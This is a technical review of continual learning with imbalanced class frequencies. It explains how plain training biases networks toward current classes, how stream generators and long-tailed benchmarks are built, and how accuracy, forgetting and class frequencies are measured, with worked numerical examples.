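# Unequal class frequencies in continual learning: what networks retain, forget and favour

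## Learning from a stream in which some classes are rare

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive over time and change in composition. For example, a household robot might learn to name the objects in front of its camera. It sees cups every day, umbrellas when it rains, and a fire extinguisher perhaps twice a year. Each kind of object is a class, and the labelled pictures, in order of arrival, form the stream. The robot's neural network keeps training as they come in. It will eventually have to recognise a fire extinguisher months after it last trained on one.

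Real recordings are similarly imbalanced. For *Wanderlust*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) labelled 105 categories of outdoor object in about 17.5 hours of first-person video that a graduate student had collected over nine months. A few categories accounted for a great many of the labelled instances, and most had few. The student passed some places very often and others rarely, and the gaps between sightings of the same category varied. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, objected that most research on forgetting assumed perfectly balanced observations, whereas humans and animals learn from observations that are correlated in time and severely imbalanced.

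### What one picture does to a classifier

Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, split a classifier into two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers z, the feature vector. The output layer holds a weight vector Aᵢ and a single number bᵢ, the bias, for each class i. From these it computes a score for the class, called its logit:

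oᵢ = Aᵢ · z + bᵢ

A class can get a high logit because its weights point in the same direction as the features, which is what one wants. It can also get one because its weight vector is long or its bias is large, whatever the picture shows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. According to *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning* (2020), nearly all continual-learning methods for classification used this design at the time.

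Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the output layer, the gradient is the error in the output times the feature vector z. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) writes out this factorisation, although its appendix prints the error with the sign reversed. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weights of class i by −η(pᵢ − yᵢ)z, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other.

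Suppose the robot knows three classes, and a picture of a cup produces logits of 2 for cup, 1 for plate and 0 for fire extinguisher. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step raises the cup's bias by 0.033 and lowers the plate's by 0.024 and the fire extinguisher's by 0.009. The weight vectors move in the same proportions, and the gradient also passes back to the feature extractor and changes it. A picture with no fire extinguisher in it has therefore made the network slightly less likely to predict one. Each further decrease is smaller, because the probability is already lower, but the decreases add up over a month of cups if nothing offsets them. More generally, Lesort and colleagues write that training enlarges the weight vectors and biases of the current classes and shrinks those of past ones.

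### Three ways to order the same data

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting in simple networks, even after a small amount of training on new data. Lack of capacity does not explain this forgetting, since the same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves them.

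Ordinary training shuffles the whole dataset, so cups and fire extinguishers arrive mixed together, and updates that favour a class alternate with updates against it from one batch to the next.

In a class-incremental stream, the standard test-bed for forgetting, the classes are not all mixed together. The data come in stretches called experiences (many papers call them tasks), and each experience introduces new classes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) specifies that no two experiences share a class. The network must still tell apart all the classes it has met so far. Plain training, meaning gradient descent on the incoming data with no method to prevent forgetting, makes the network forget each class as soon as the next ones start, according to *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati,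 Cossu and colleagues, 2023).

In a stream with repetition, the data are not shuffled, but old classes return at rates that the learner does not choose. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that explores a large building and revisits similar things in different rooms. The paper places such streams on a scale according to the probability that a class returns in a given experience. If the probability is 0, the result is the standard class-incremental stream. If it is 1, once a class has appeared, it appears in every later experience. Researchers use random generators to build the streams in between from ordinary image datasets.

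Replay is also a form of repetition, but the learner controls it. The learner stores some past examples in a buffer of limited size and trains on them again alongside new data. Tamajo and colleagues, who use the older name rehearsal, train the network to minimise a weighted sum of the loss on the stored examples and the loss on the new ones, typically with a weight of one half each. The learner also needs a rule for which examples to keep, such as reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. Replay repeats the same stored pictures, whereas a class that returns by itself can bring new ones.

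### Frequency, quantity, recency and difficulty

Calling a class in a stream "rare" is ambiguous. A robot might have few pictures of fire extinguishers, or many pictures that all come from a single afternoon. It might have seen one yesterday for the first time in six months. Fire extinguishers might also be hard to tell from a red vase.

Occurrence frequency is the expected share of experiences in which a class appears. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) give the simplest case in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, where each experience draws two of ten classes at random, so every class has an occurrence frequency of 0.2 and returns after five experiences on average. Because the frequency is an expected value, a class with a low frequency can still appear several times early in a finite stream by chance.

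Sample share is the fraction of all training examples that belong to a class. It often correlates with occurrence frequency but doesn't have to, as these two invented classes in a stream of 100 experiences show.

| | Kettle | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Experiences in which it appears | 50 | 2 |
| Pictures per appearance | 20 | 500 |
| Pictures in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Experiences since it last appeared | 3 | 3 |
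| Accuracy after shuffled training on balanced data | 80% | 80% |

The imbalance factor, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 1 for this pair, so a correction that weights classes by their number of examples would give kettles and umbrellas the same weight. But kettles appear in every second experience on average, while the network may have to retain umbrellas through dozens of experiences that contain none.

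Two classes with the same occurrence frequency can also have quite different total numbers of images, if one of them appears in experiences with more classes. In the streams that Hemati and colleagues generated in 2023, every experience holds a fixed number of images, split equally among the classes present. With 2,000 images per experience, a class has 500 if it arrives with three others and 50 if it arrives with thirty-nine.

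Recency is how long ago the class last appeared. A class's frequency determines the average gap between its appearances, but the current gap can differ. If each experience has an independent one-in-ten chance of containing a class, there is about a 12% chance that the class will be absent from a run of twenty experiences. In 2022, Lesort and colleagues tested whether this irregularity matters by lowering the chance of drawing a class again just after it had appeared, which makes the gaps more even without changing their average. They found no discernible effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with two classes per experience. They limited the conclusion to streams in which each experience contains a fairly large share of all classes, so the experiment gives little guidance about a class that returns once in a hundred experiences.

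Classes can still differ in difficulty when the other three are equal. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) cites recent findings that classifiers perform very unevenly across classes even when every class has the same number of samples. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) measures this gap as the average score of the easiest few classes minus that of the hardest few, using ten of each for the hundred classes of the photograph dataset CIFAR-100. Networks also forget unevenly. Tamajo and colleagues gave every old class an equal share of replay and still found that networks forgot some classes far more than others.

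If the rare class in an experiment is also a hard one, its low accuracy could be due to its rarity or its difficulty. Researchers can help separate the two by randomly reassigning frequencies to classes between experiments, as Lesort and colleagues did in their 2022 code. They can also compare each class's accuracy with the accuracy it reaches after shuffled, balanced training.

### Measuring accuracy

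The obvious measure, the share of pictures in the stream that the network gets right, is close to useless for rare classes. Suppose the robot is tested on 1,000 pictures in the proportions it meets in daily life, with 190 from each of five common classes and 5 from each of ten rare ones. If it gets 180 right in each common class and none in the rare classes, it scores 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, even though it cannot recognise ten of the fifteen classes.

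Average class accuracy is the mean of the test accuracies of all classes, with each class weighted equally. For the same robot it is (5 × 94.7%) / 15 = 31.6%, which describes its performance much better.

Weighting classes equally in the average helps less when there are few rare classes. If ten classes out of a hundred are rare, complete failure on all of them lowers average class accuracy by at most ten points. Hemati and colleagues tested this case in their 2023 experiments on CIFAR-100, with ninety classes at an occurrence frequency of 1.0 and ten at 0.1. Plain training reached an average class accuracy of 58.0%, which seems respectable for a method with no protection against forgetting.

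They also reported a missing-class accuracy of 5.0%, measured on classes that the network has seen earlier but that are absent from the current experience. Together, the two figures imply that the ninety frequent classes averaged about 63 or 64%.

The gap is so wide because only the ten infrequent classes can be missing. A class with an occurrence frequency of 1.0 is in every experience, so it never counts as missing. At the end of a run, about nine of the infrequent classes are absent. Missing-class accuracy in this stream therefore measures performance almost entirely on infrequent classes that the network was not just trained on.

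That reading does not hold for other streams. If eighty classes have a frequency of 0.9 and twenty have a frequency of 0.1, an experience will lack, on average, 8 of the frequent classes and 18 of the infrequent ones, so nearly a third of the missing classes are frequent. If all classes have a frequency of 0.2, the measure covers about four fifths of them and reflects retention in general.

### Measuring forgetting

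Low accuracy on a class can mean that the network forgot it or that it never learned it properly. Measures of forgetting try to separate these by comparing present accuracy with accuracy at some earlier point. The choice of earlier point can change the result considerably, and figures from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, use the example of a task on which accuracy is 0.7 when the network first learns it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more. Their definition takes the drop from the earlier peak, which is 0.3. Counting from the first learning gives 0.2. Tamajo and colleagues also count from the first learning but divide by the accuracy at that time, which would give 0.29. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*,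 cite a common metric that averages the drop over all later points, including the one where accuracy had risen, which gives 0.07.

All of these measures assume that a class is learned once and that accuracy on it then declines. When classes return, accuracy rises and falls many times. For such streams, Lesort and colleagues proposed in 2022 to measure how much accuracy on the absent classes falls while the network trains on the current experience, and to average that over the stream. This measure can miss poor performance on very rare classes, because accuracy that is already zero cannot fall further and so adds nothing to the total.

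For their nine months of video, Wang and colleagues instead sorted each class's accuracy scores by the time since the network had last trained on that class. They then added up the drops in accuracy relative to the shortest gap, giving longer gaps more weight. Comparing each class with itself separates the effect of recency from that of frequency, although only the rarer classes will have many scores at the long gaps.

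Even when accuracy falls to zero, a network may retain some of what it learned. Inamdar and colleagues trained networks on sequences of image tasks, then let them adapt on a few examples from an old task before testing them on it. Networks given plain training had often been close to random on old tasks, but after five examples they recovered much of their earlier accuracy and came close to networks trained with replay throughout. Their accuracy rose significantly more than on tasks they had never learned, so the examples were reviving earlier learning and not just teaching the task afresh. This recovery does not help a robot that must recognise a fire extinguisher at first sight.

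## Modelling streams with unequal class frequencies

The generators that turn image datasets into streams are short programs that set which classes go into each experience and how many pictures of each. Their rules limit what an experiment can show. Two of the generators below can make one class return less often than another, but both also tend to give that class fewer pictures in total, so an experiment with them cannot easily separate the effects of frequency and quantity.

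### Drawing a fixed number of classes

In 2022, Lesort and colleagues built their streams with a framework called SCoLe (Scaling Continual Learning). For each experience, the generator draws C of the dataset's N classes at random without replacement, and the network trains on the pictures of those classes. All N classes are available again for the next draw. The test set always covers all N classes.

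In the simplest version every class has the same chance. An example is the earlier stream with two of ten classes per experience. If cats are one of the ten, the first draw misses them with probability 9/10. Nine names then remain, so the second draw misses cats with probability 8/9. The occurrence frequency ν of cats is therefore

ν = 1 − (9/10)(8/9) = 1 − 8/10 = 0.2

The nines cancel, and the same cancellation happens for any N and C, so ν = C/N. The average gap between appearances is 1/ν.

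A given pair of classes returns much less often than either class does. Ten classes form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a returning class usually appears with different classes than before. This matters because a network without replay learns to tell two classes apart when both are in the same experience. When Lesort and colleagues allowed only some of the possible pairs, the share they allowed made an important difference to accuracy.

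When all classes are equally likely to appear, the only ways to make them rarer are to increase N or reduce C, and both change something else. Lesort and colleagues kept two classes per experience and increased N. A larger set of classes is harder to tell apart even in ordinary shuffled training, so they divided each accuracy by the accuracy after shuffled training on the same classes. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the class mix of one experience is from that of the whole dataset. This divergence equals log(N/C), or −log ν. In this version of SCoLe, then, whenever classes return less often, each experience also covers a smaller share of the classes.

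### Making some classes rarer

Lesort and colleagues gave classes different frequencies by replacing the equal chances with a fixed list of unequal ones. Their code starts with the weights N, N − 1, and so on down to 1, raises each to a power d, and divides the results by their total so that they add up to one. For five classes, the chances on a single draw are as follows.

| Power d | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
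|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.291 | 0.164 | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.706 | 0.231 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

The experiments used powers up to 10. With a hundred classes, a power of 2 already makes the most likely class 10,000 times as likely as the least likely one per draw. Even with ten draws per experience, the least likely class would appear about once in 30,000 experiences, so a stream of a thousand experiences would almost certainly not contain it.

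The chance p on a single draw is not yet the occurrence frequency, because each experience involves several draws. Lesort and colleagues estimate the frequency with the formula

ν = 1 − ∏ (1 − p · N/(N − i)), for i from 0 to C − 1

The factor N/(N − i) accounts for the i classes already drawn, whose removal raises the chances of those that remain. A small invented example can test its accuracy. Three classes have single-draw probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the generator draws two different classes per experience. It draws the first class immediately with probability 0.5, after the second class with probability 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.214, and after the third with probability 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.125. The exact frequency of the first class is the sum, 0.839.

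| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on a single draw | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Exact occurrence frequency | 0.839 | 0.675 | 0.486 | 2 |
| Frequency by the formula | 0.875 | 0.615 | 0.440 | 1.93 |

The formula is an approximation, because its frequencies do not add up to two, as they should when every experience contains two classes. It would be exact if the classes already drawn always had average probability. But common classes tend to be drawn first, which leaves rare classes with a higher chance of being drawn next than the formula assumes. The formula can also give impossible results. With three classes and two draws, a class with p = 0.8 gets a frequency of 1.04.

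This is probably not a serious problem for the published experiments. With ten draws from a hundred classes, the correction factor never exceeds 1.10, and Lesort and colleagues report some of their results in frequency ranges that each span a factor of ten. The formula would matter more to someone who wanted to give a single class an exact frequency, such as 0.1.

Drawing without replacement also makes class frequencies less unequal than the draw probabilities. The first class in the table is 2.5 times as likely as the third to be picked on a single draw but appears only 1.7 times as often.

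In SCoLe, classes that appear more often also supply more samples. In the published code, each appearance of a class includes the same full set of its training pictures, so when classes are equal in size, a class's share of the samples is ν/C, or 42%, 34% and 24% in the example. To check whether repeating the same pictures mattered, Lesort and colleagues applied a randomly chosen distortion, such as blur, fog or noise, in each experience.

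### Dealing each picture once

Hemati and colleagues published two generators in 2023. The simpler one, the slot-based generator, divides every experience into a fixed number of slots and fills each slot with pictures of a single class. It gives all classes the same number of slots and uses every picture in the dataset exactly once. With ten classes and five experiences, the number of slots has the following effect.

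| Slots per experience | Appearances of each class | Occurrence frequency | Share of its pictures that a class brings each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | All |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | Half |
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | A fifth |

With two slots, the generator produces the standard class-incremental stream, and with ten, every experience contains every class. Unlike SCoLe, it changes how often classes return without changing how many images the network trains on, and returning classes have new images. However, the dataset limits the length of the stream. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class that appeared a hundred times would have five images each time.

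The slot-based generator also cannot make one class rarer than another. A small change, giving classes unequal numbers of slots, would reproduce the earlier example of kettles and umbrellas, where both classes have the same number of pictures but one is split into fifty small portions and the other into two large ones.

### Filling in an occurrence matrix

The other generator, which Hemati and colleagues call sampling-based, does allow unequal frequencies. It starts with an occurrence matrix of zeros, with a row for each class and a column for each experience. For each class, it randomly picks the experience in which the class first appears and writes a 1 there. In each later experience, it independently writes another 1 with the class's repetition probability.

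Finally, the generator picks pictures at random from the dataset, the same number for every class present. When a class returns, its pictures can therefore include both repeats and new ones, and the stream can be as long as the researcher likes.

Here is an invented stream of six experiences with 60 pictures each.

| Class | Repetition probability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Pictures in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
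| Cup | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 170 |
| Plate | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 110 |
| Umbrella | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Fire extinguisher | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| *Pictures per class present* | | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 360 |

Umbrellas first appear in experience 2. For the next four experiences, the random numbers were 0.55, 0.18, 0.90 and 0.71. Only 0.18 is below 0.3, so umbrellas return once, in experience 4. Cups are the only class in experience 5, so they make up all 60 of its pictures, which is more than a third of all the cup pictures.

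A class's occurrence frequency differs from its repetition probability because its first appearance is guaranteed. If fire extinguishers first appear in experience 3 of six and have a repetition probability of 0.1, their expected number of appearances is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, a frequency of 0.22. In a stream of 500 experiences, the difference is negligible for a class with the same repetition probability that starts at the beginning, since its expected frequency is 0.102. But if the class starts in experience 400, its expected frequency over the whole stream is only 0.022.

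The first-occurrence distribution is therefore an important setting. Hemati and colleagues mostly use a geometric distribution, in which the probability that a class first occurs in experience i is proportional to (1 − q)^(i−1) q. If q is 1, all classes first occur in the first experience, and lower values spread their first occurrences across later experiences. For one set of streams with 500 experiences, they chose q = 0.01, which puts about 72% of first occurrences in the first quarter of the stream.

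The same generator produced the streams for a 2023 competition that Hemati and colleagues described in 2024. Each of the six streams had 50 experiences of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images. In two streams, all classes had the same repetition probability, 0.04 or 0.05. In the other four, the probability was proportional to 1/r^e, where r is the class's rank and e was between 0.6 and 0.8. If the top class has a probability of 1 and e is 0.8, the tenth class has a probability of 0.16 and the hundredth 0.025, so the hundredth would return only about once after its first appearance.

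Basic SCoLe and the sampling-based generator both choose the classes in each experience independently of the previous experience. Real objects often appear in bursts. During a rainy week, the robot might see umbrellas five days in a row and then none for a month. If umbrellas have an independent 0.2 probability of appearing in each experience, the probability that they appear in all of the next five is only 0.0003. Neither generator models which classes tend to appear together, such as knives and forks.

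Lesort and colleagues did try one departure from independent draws, the penalty on recent classes, which made no discernible difference on CIFAR-10. With five equally likely classes and a penalty of 2, the probability of each of the two classes just drawn falls from 0.2 to 0.125 on the next draw, and that of each of the other three rises to 0.25. This is the opposite of a burst, in which recent classes are more likely to recur. If the classes had unequal probabilities, the penalty would also make common classes less frequent, because it would apply to them most often.

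### Unequal class sizes

Other researchers make classes unequal in size and do not repeat them later in the stream. They usually take the sizes from a long-tailed distribution, with a few large head classes and many small tail classes.

One such distribution is Zipf's law, in which the share of the item with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α. It originally described word frequencies. In *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) reproduce head-camera recordings showing that the frequencies of objects infants see are also highly skewed. They built a simulated playroom in which an agent learns by trial and error to lift the object named in an instruction. Each round, they drew three of fifty objects without replacement, with α = 3. On a single draw from all fifty, the most common object has an 83% chance of being chosen, and the rarest is 125,000 times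 less likely. Objects recur in this playroom, so the law sets how often each one appears. It can also set the number of pictures per class.

For class-incremental streams, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, used an exponential distribution instead. Each class is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor. If F is the imbalance factor and there are N classes, the size of the class with rank r is

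n(r) = n(1) · F^(−(r−1)/(N−1))

Liu and colleagues express imbalance as the size of the smallest class divided by that of the largest, so their standard setting of 0.01 corresponds to an imbalance factor of 100.

The imbalance factor alone gives little information about the sizes of the classes in the middle. The table compares two versions of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 500 pictures and the smallest has 5.

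| | Exponential | Zipf, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class | 500 | 500 |
| 2nd class | 477 | 250 |
| 10th class | 329 | 50 |
| 50th class | 51 | 10 |
| 100th class | 5 | 5 |
| Pictures in total | about 10,900 | about 2,600 |
| Share of the ten largest classes | 38% | 56% |

Under Zipf's law, class sizes drop steeply at first, and most classes are in a long, flat tail. The imbalance factor is N^α, so it grows with the number of classes, N. In the exponential model, the researcher sets this factor directly.

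In 2020, Chrysakis and Moens built highly imbalanced streams by giving each class a retention factor, the fraction of its pictures that stays in the stream. For example, factors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 would reduce three classes of 5,000 pictures to 5,000, 500 and 50. This method is more flexible than a formula because the factors can be chosen freely, but like a formula, it controls only how much data each class has.

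### Ordering the long tail

Once the class sizes are fixed, a class-incremental stream also needs an order for the classes, and Liu and colleagues defined two. In the ordered version, the largest classes come first and the smallest last, as might happen if a company begins with the products that are easiest to photograph. In the shuffled version, the order is random. In both, the first experience contains half of all classes, and the rest are split equally among later experiences.

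The order of the classes determines where the imbalance falls. One example uses the exponential sizes in the table, with fifty classes in the first experience and ten in each of the next five. In the ordered version, the first experience contains 91% of all pictures, and its largest class is about ten times the size of its smallest. The last experience has only about 60 pictures, divided fairly evenly at 5 to 8 per class. Most of the imbalance is therefore between experiences. In the shuffled version, a class of 400 pictures can be in the same experience as a class of 6.

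The ordered version also always has the network train on the largest classes first and the smallest last, so the largest have had the most time to be forgotten. Low accuracy could then be due to forgetting on a head class and to lack of data on a tail class. Shuffling removes the link between size and recency on average, though not in any single run.

In 2026, Zhang and He, in *Dual-Imbalance Continual Learning for Real-World Food Recognition*, added a further inequality. Their streams have long-tailed class sizes, and the number of new classes also differs from one experience to the next. For T experiences, they make the number of classes in experience t proportional to

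s(t) = ρ^((t−1)/(T−1))

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and then they shuffle the experiences. With a hundred classes, five experiences and ρ = 0.1, the numbers of classes are 46, 26, 15, 8 and 5, in random order. Zhang and He argue that small experiences produce noisy updates that easily disrupt earlier learning, so a tail class that arrives with few others could do particular damage.

Classes never return in these streams, so they all have the same occurrence frequency, however unequal their sizes. This makes the streams useful for isolating the effect of class size, but an odd way to model food. Zhang and He note that a few popular foods dominate what people eat. Those foods have many pictures because people eat them repeatedly, whereas the stream presents all the pictures of rice in one experience and never shows rice again.

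### Frequencies that change

In most of the models so far, the probability of each class stays fixed once the class has appeared, but outside the laboratory it often changes. Wang, Minku and Yao, in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, give the example of sensors in a building, where faults are rare at first but become more frequent if the damage gets worse. This changes the class prior, which is the probability of a fault before one looks at the data, but not what a fault looks like. The prior can change abruptly or gradually.

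Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022), in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams*, point out that the rare class can become the common one and that earlier conditions can return. Classes can also appear and disappear gradually. Sun, Tang and colleagues, in *Online Ensemble Learning of Data Streams with Gradually Evolved Classes*, criticise previous studies for treating these changes as momentary events.

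Some of the generators can produce such changes with little extra work. The repetition probabilities of the sampling-based generator could vary over time, although the 2023 competition kept them constant. Lesort and colleagues changed the set of available classes in a few SCoLe experiments. After 500 experiences, they removed half of the CIFAR-10 classes in one experiment and replaced five classes with the other five in another.

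In a cyclic version with CIFAR-100, the generator draws five classes from a window of ten that slowly moves through all hundred. A full cycle lasts from 50 to 500 experiences. In a 500-experience cycle, the window moves on by one class every five experiences, so each class is available for about 50 experiences, appears in half of them, and is absent for the next 450. In a 50-experience cycle, each class is available for about 5 experiences and absent for 45. Its long-run frequency is 0.05 in both cases, the same as if the generator drew five of the hundred classes at random each time.

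This cycle is the closest these generators come to seasons or bursts. It also shows that the average frequency can be an incomplete description, since a frequency of 0.05 can mean that a class returns about every twenty experiences or that it appears often for a while and then disappears for a very long time. But the cycle is perfectly regular and treats all classes alike, so it does not combine bursts with unequal frequencies, as the umbrella and the fire extinguisher would.

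### Estimating frequencies while learning

The researcher who writes a generator knows the class frequencies, but the learner usually has no access to them. Any method that gives rare classes special treatment therefore has to estimate the frequencies from the stream.

The obvious estimate is a running share. After t examples, the estimated share w of a class is the number of its examples so far divided by t. A learner can update this without storing any data:

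w(t) = ((t − 1) · w(t−1) + x(t)) / t

Here x(t) is 1 if example t belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. Because every new example counts for only 1/t, the estimate becomes more stable over time but also slower to react. Wang, Minku and Yao, in *A Learning Framework for Online Class Imbalance Learning*, proposed a time-decayed class size instead:

w(t) = η · w(t−1) + (1 − η) · x(t)

The decay factor η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.9, the newest example always counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, and so on.

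The two estimates were compared on streams of 1,000 recordings from a gearbox, some made when a gear had a chipped tooth. When the classes kept a constant ratio of nine to one, the running share was more stable and accurate. In another stream, 90% of the first 500 examples were faulty, and 10% of the rest. After the change, the two formulas give these average estimates of the faulty class's share.

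| Examples since the change | True share | Running share | Time-decayed size, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At the end of the stream, the running share is still equal for the two classes, whereas the decayed estimate was correct after about fifty examples.

The estimate's weakness is noise. In *Resampling-Based Ensemble Methods for Online Class Imbalance Learning*, the same researchers call η = 0.9 a reasonable balance between speed and variance for their experiments. If examples are independent, this setting makes the estimate about as noisy as the class's share of the last 19 examples. That may be enough for a class with a share of 10%. For a class that makes up one example in a thousand, the estimate jumps to at least 0.1 whenever the class appears and falls back below 0.001 about 45 examples later, so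 it is almost never close to the true share. A decay factor of 0.999 would make the estimate much steadier, but it would take nearly 700 examples to correct half of an error.

When a stream arrives in experiences, the estimate also describes the current experience rather than how often classes return. Suppose an experience contains 2,000 shuffled pictures of four classes. With η = 0.9, everything before the last hundred or so pictures has practically no weight. The estimate is then about a quarter for each of the four classes and zero for any absent class, however often it appeared before.

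To estimate occurrence frequency, the learner has to count experiences. For a replay method that selects classes within a certain range of frequencies, Lesort and colleagues divided the number of experiences in which a class had appeared by the number of experiences so far, and used the result only after the class had appeared several times. In their printed pseudocode, replaying a class also raises its count, so the estimate is closer to how often the network has trained on the class than to how often the class has recurred in the environment.

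Hemati and colleagues, who also needed the information for replay, kept only the number of times each class had appeared. This is enough to compare how often classes repeat if they all start together. But a class that first arrives in experience 400 and then appears in half of the next hundred experiences has about 50 appearances by experience 500, as many as a class that has appeared in every tenth experience from the start. To estimate the repetition probability, one can divide the number of appearances after the guaranteed first one by the number of experiences since then.

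Estimating the frequency of a rare class requires a long stream. If appearances are independent, it takes about 900 experiences to estimate a frequency of 0.1 with a typical relative error of 10%, and about 9,900 for a frequency of 0.01. Early luck can also distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose a class with a true frequency of 0.005 appears four times in the first forty experiences. Its estimated frequency is then 0.1, and on average it will not fall below 0.01 until about experience 760.

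If frequencies drift, counts over the whole stream adjust as slowly as they did for the gearbox. The learner could apply the decayed formula once per experience, but the memory would have to span many gaps between appearances to be useful for a rare class. A class with a frequency of 0.01 has a 13% chance of being absent from 200 experiences in a row. Such an absence doesn't show whether the class has become rarer, has disappeared or is absent by chance.

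A wrong estimate of class frequencies can also do harm. Wang, Minku and Yao used their estimate to decide how often to train on each gearbox example. When the common class suddenly became the rare one, accuracy on it at first fell further than it did without any correction, because their methods still favoured the other class.

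## What plain training retains at each frequency

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) reports that plain training on a class-incremental stream of handwritten digits leaves accuracy at almost zero on all but the newest two digits. When every class appears in every experience, the network forgets little. Between these extremes, networks retain classes better the more often they appear, but classes with the same frequency can still end up with very different accuracies.

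Simpson (2015) ran an early experiment on this middle range in *Use it or Lose it*. He took 75 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave each its own arbitrary label and split them into three groups of 25. Each training image came from the first group with 80% probability, from the second with 15% and from the third with 5%. An untrained network learned the first group fastest and the other two proportionally more slowly.

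He then took a network that already knew all 75 images and changed the three groups' probabilities to 99%, 1% and 0%. The network kept recognising the first group without errors. Its errors on the second group rose at once, fell partway back and then levelled off at a fairly high rate, while its errors on the third kept rising. Each image in the second group came up about once in 2,500 steps, compared with once in 25 for the first.

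In this second run, though, another network replaced the real training images with ones it generated from memory. That network kept training on its own output, so some of the errors may come from degraded pictures. Simpson also tested on the same 75 images, which measures memory for particular pictures rather than the ability to recognise new members of a class.

### Classes that appear once

*LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) generates streams from logical rules about when classes may appear. One rule allows the digit zero in exactly one of ten experiences. After plain training, average accuracy was 88%, but accuracy on zeros was 0%. Zero accounts for a tenth of the average, so accuracy on the other nine digits must have averaged about 98%.

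In the CIFAR-100 version, the fifteen classes of flowers, fruit, vegetables and trees appear in only one of fifty experiences. Average accuracy was 62%, but accuracy on the plants was again 0%. The network had started with features learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When Lorello and colleagues froze those features and trained only the layers above them, accuracy on the plants was still 0%. A network can therefore forget a class completely without any damage to its main feature extractor.

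In another pair of streams, some groups of classes returned in a cycle. The network's final accuracy on these classes was 47% for MNIST and 40% for CIFAR-100. The standard deviations were over 20 points, perhaps because some streams ended soon after a group's last appearance and others long after.

The digit zero has an occurrence frequency of 0.1 over its stream. Other networks retain much more of a class with that frequency, but their streams are longer, and the class comes back dozens of times.

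### Relearning a forgotten class

Inamdar and colleagues revived apparently forgotten tasks with a few examples. Earlier, in 2022, Lesort and colleagues tested whether repeated visits to a task strengthen what the network retains of it. They followed one task, telling apart five CIFAR-100 classes, through a stream of distracting tasks. Each distractor used five other classes and scrambled the pixel positions, which destroys the local patterns that image networks normally rely on. They trained the network to learn each task fully before moving on.

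When tested directly, the network seemed to forget the first task completely each time, even if the task returned at every fifth step. In another test, the network first trained on the task for one epoch, which is a single pass through its training pictures. Accuracy after this refresher fell only slowly if the task never returned. If it did return, accuracy tended to rise from visit to visit, and rose faster when visits were more frequent.

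One epoch here is about 2,500 pictures, a much larger refresher than the five examples Inamdar and colleagues used. In these results, the effect of a visit can outlast several unrelated tasks, and the effects of successive visits add up.

However, the gain from each visit may be small. *NeuMoSync* (2026) reports that most of the existing methods it compared on a recurring task improved little with each return and soon plateaued, although none got worse. The paper measured accuracy on the training pictures after two epochs, which may leave less room for improvement than testing on new pictures.

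### When all classes are equally frequent

Lesort and colleagues found that what a network retains from each visit to a class adds up, so that it eventually recognises absent classes without a refresher. They trained a network on pairs of MNIST digits in a fixed order. A single pass through the sequence showed only forgetting, but accuracy on all the digits rose when they repeated the sequence. When they drew the pairs at random, most of the training methods they tried eventually reached the accuracy of training on shuffled data.

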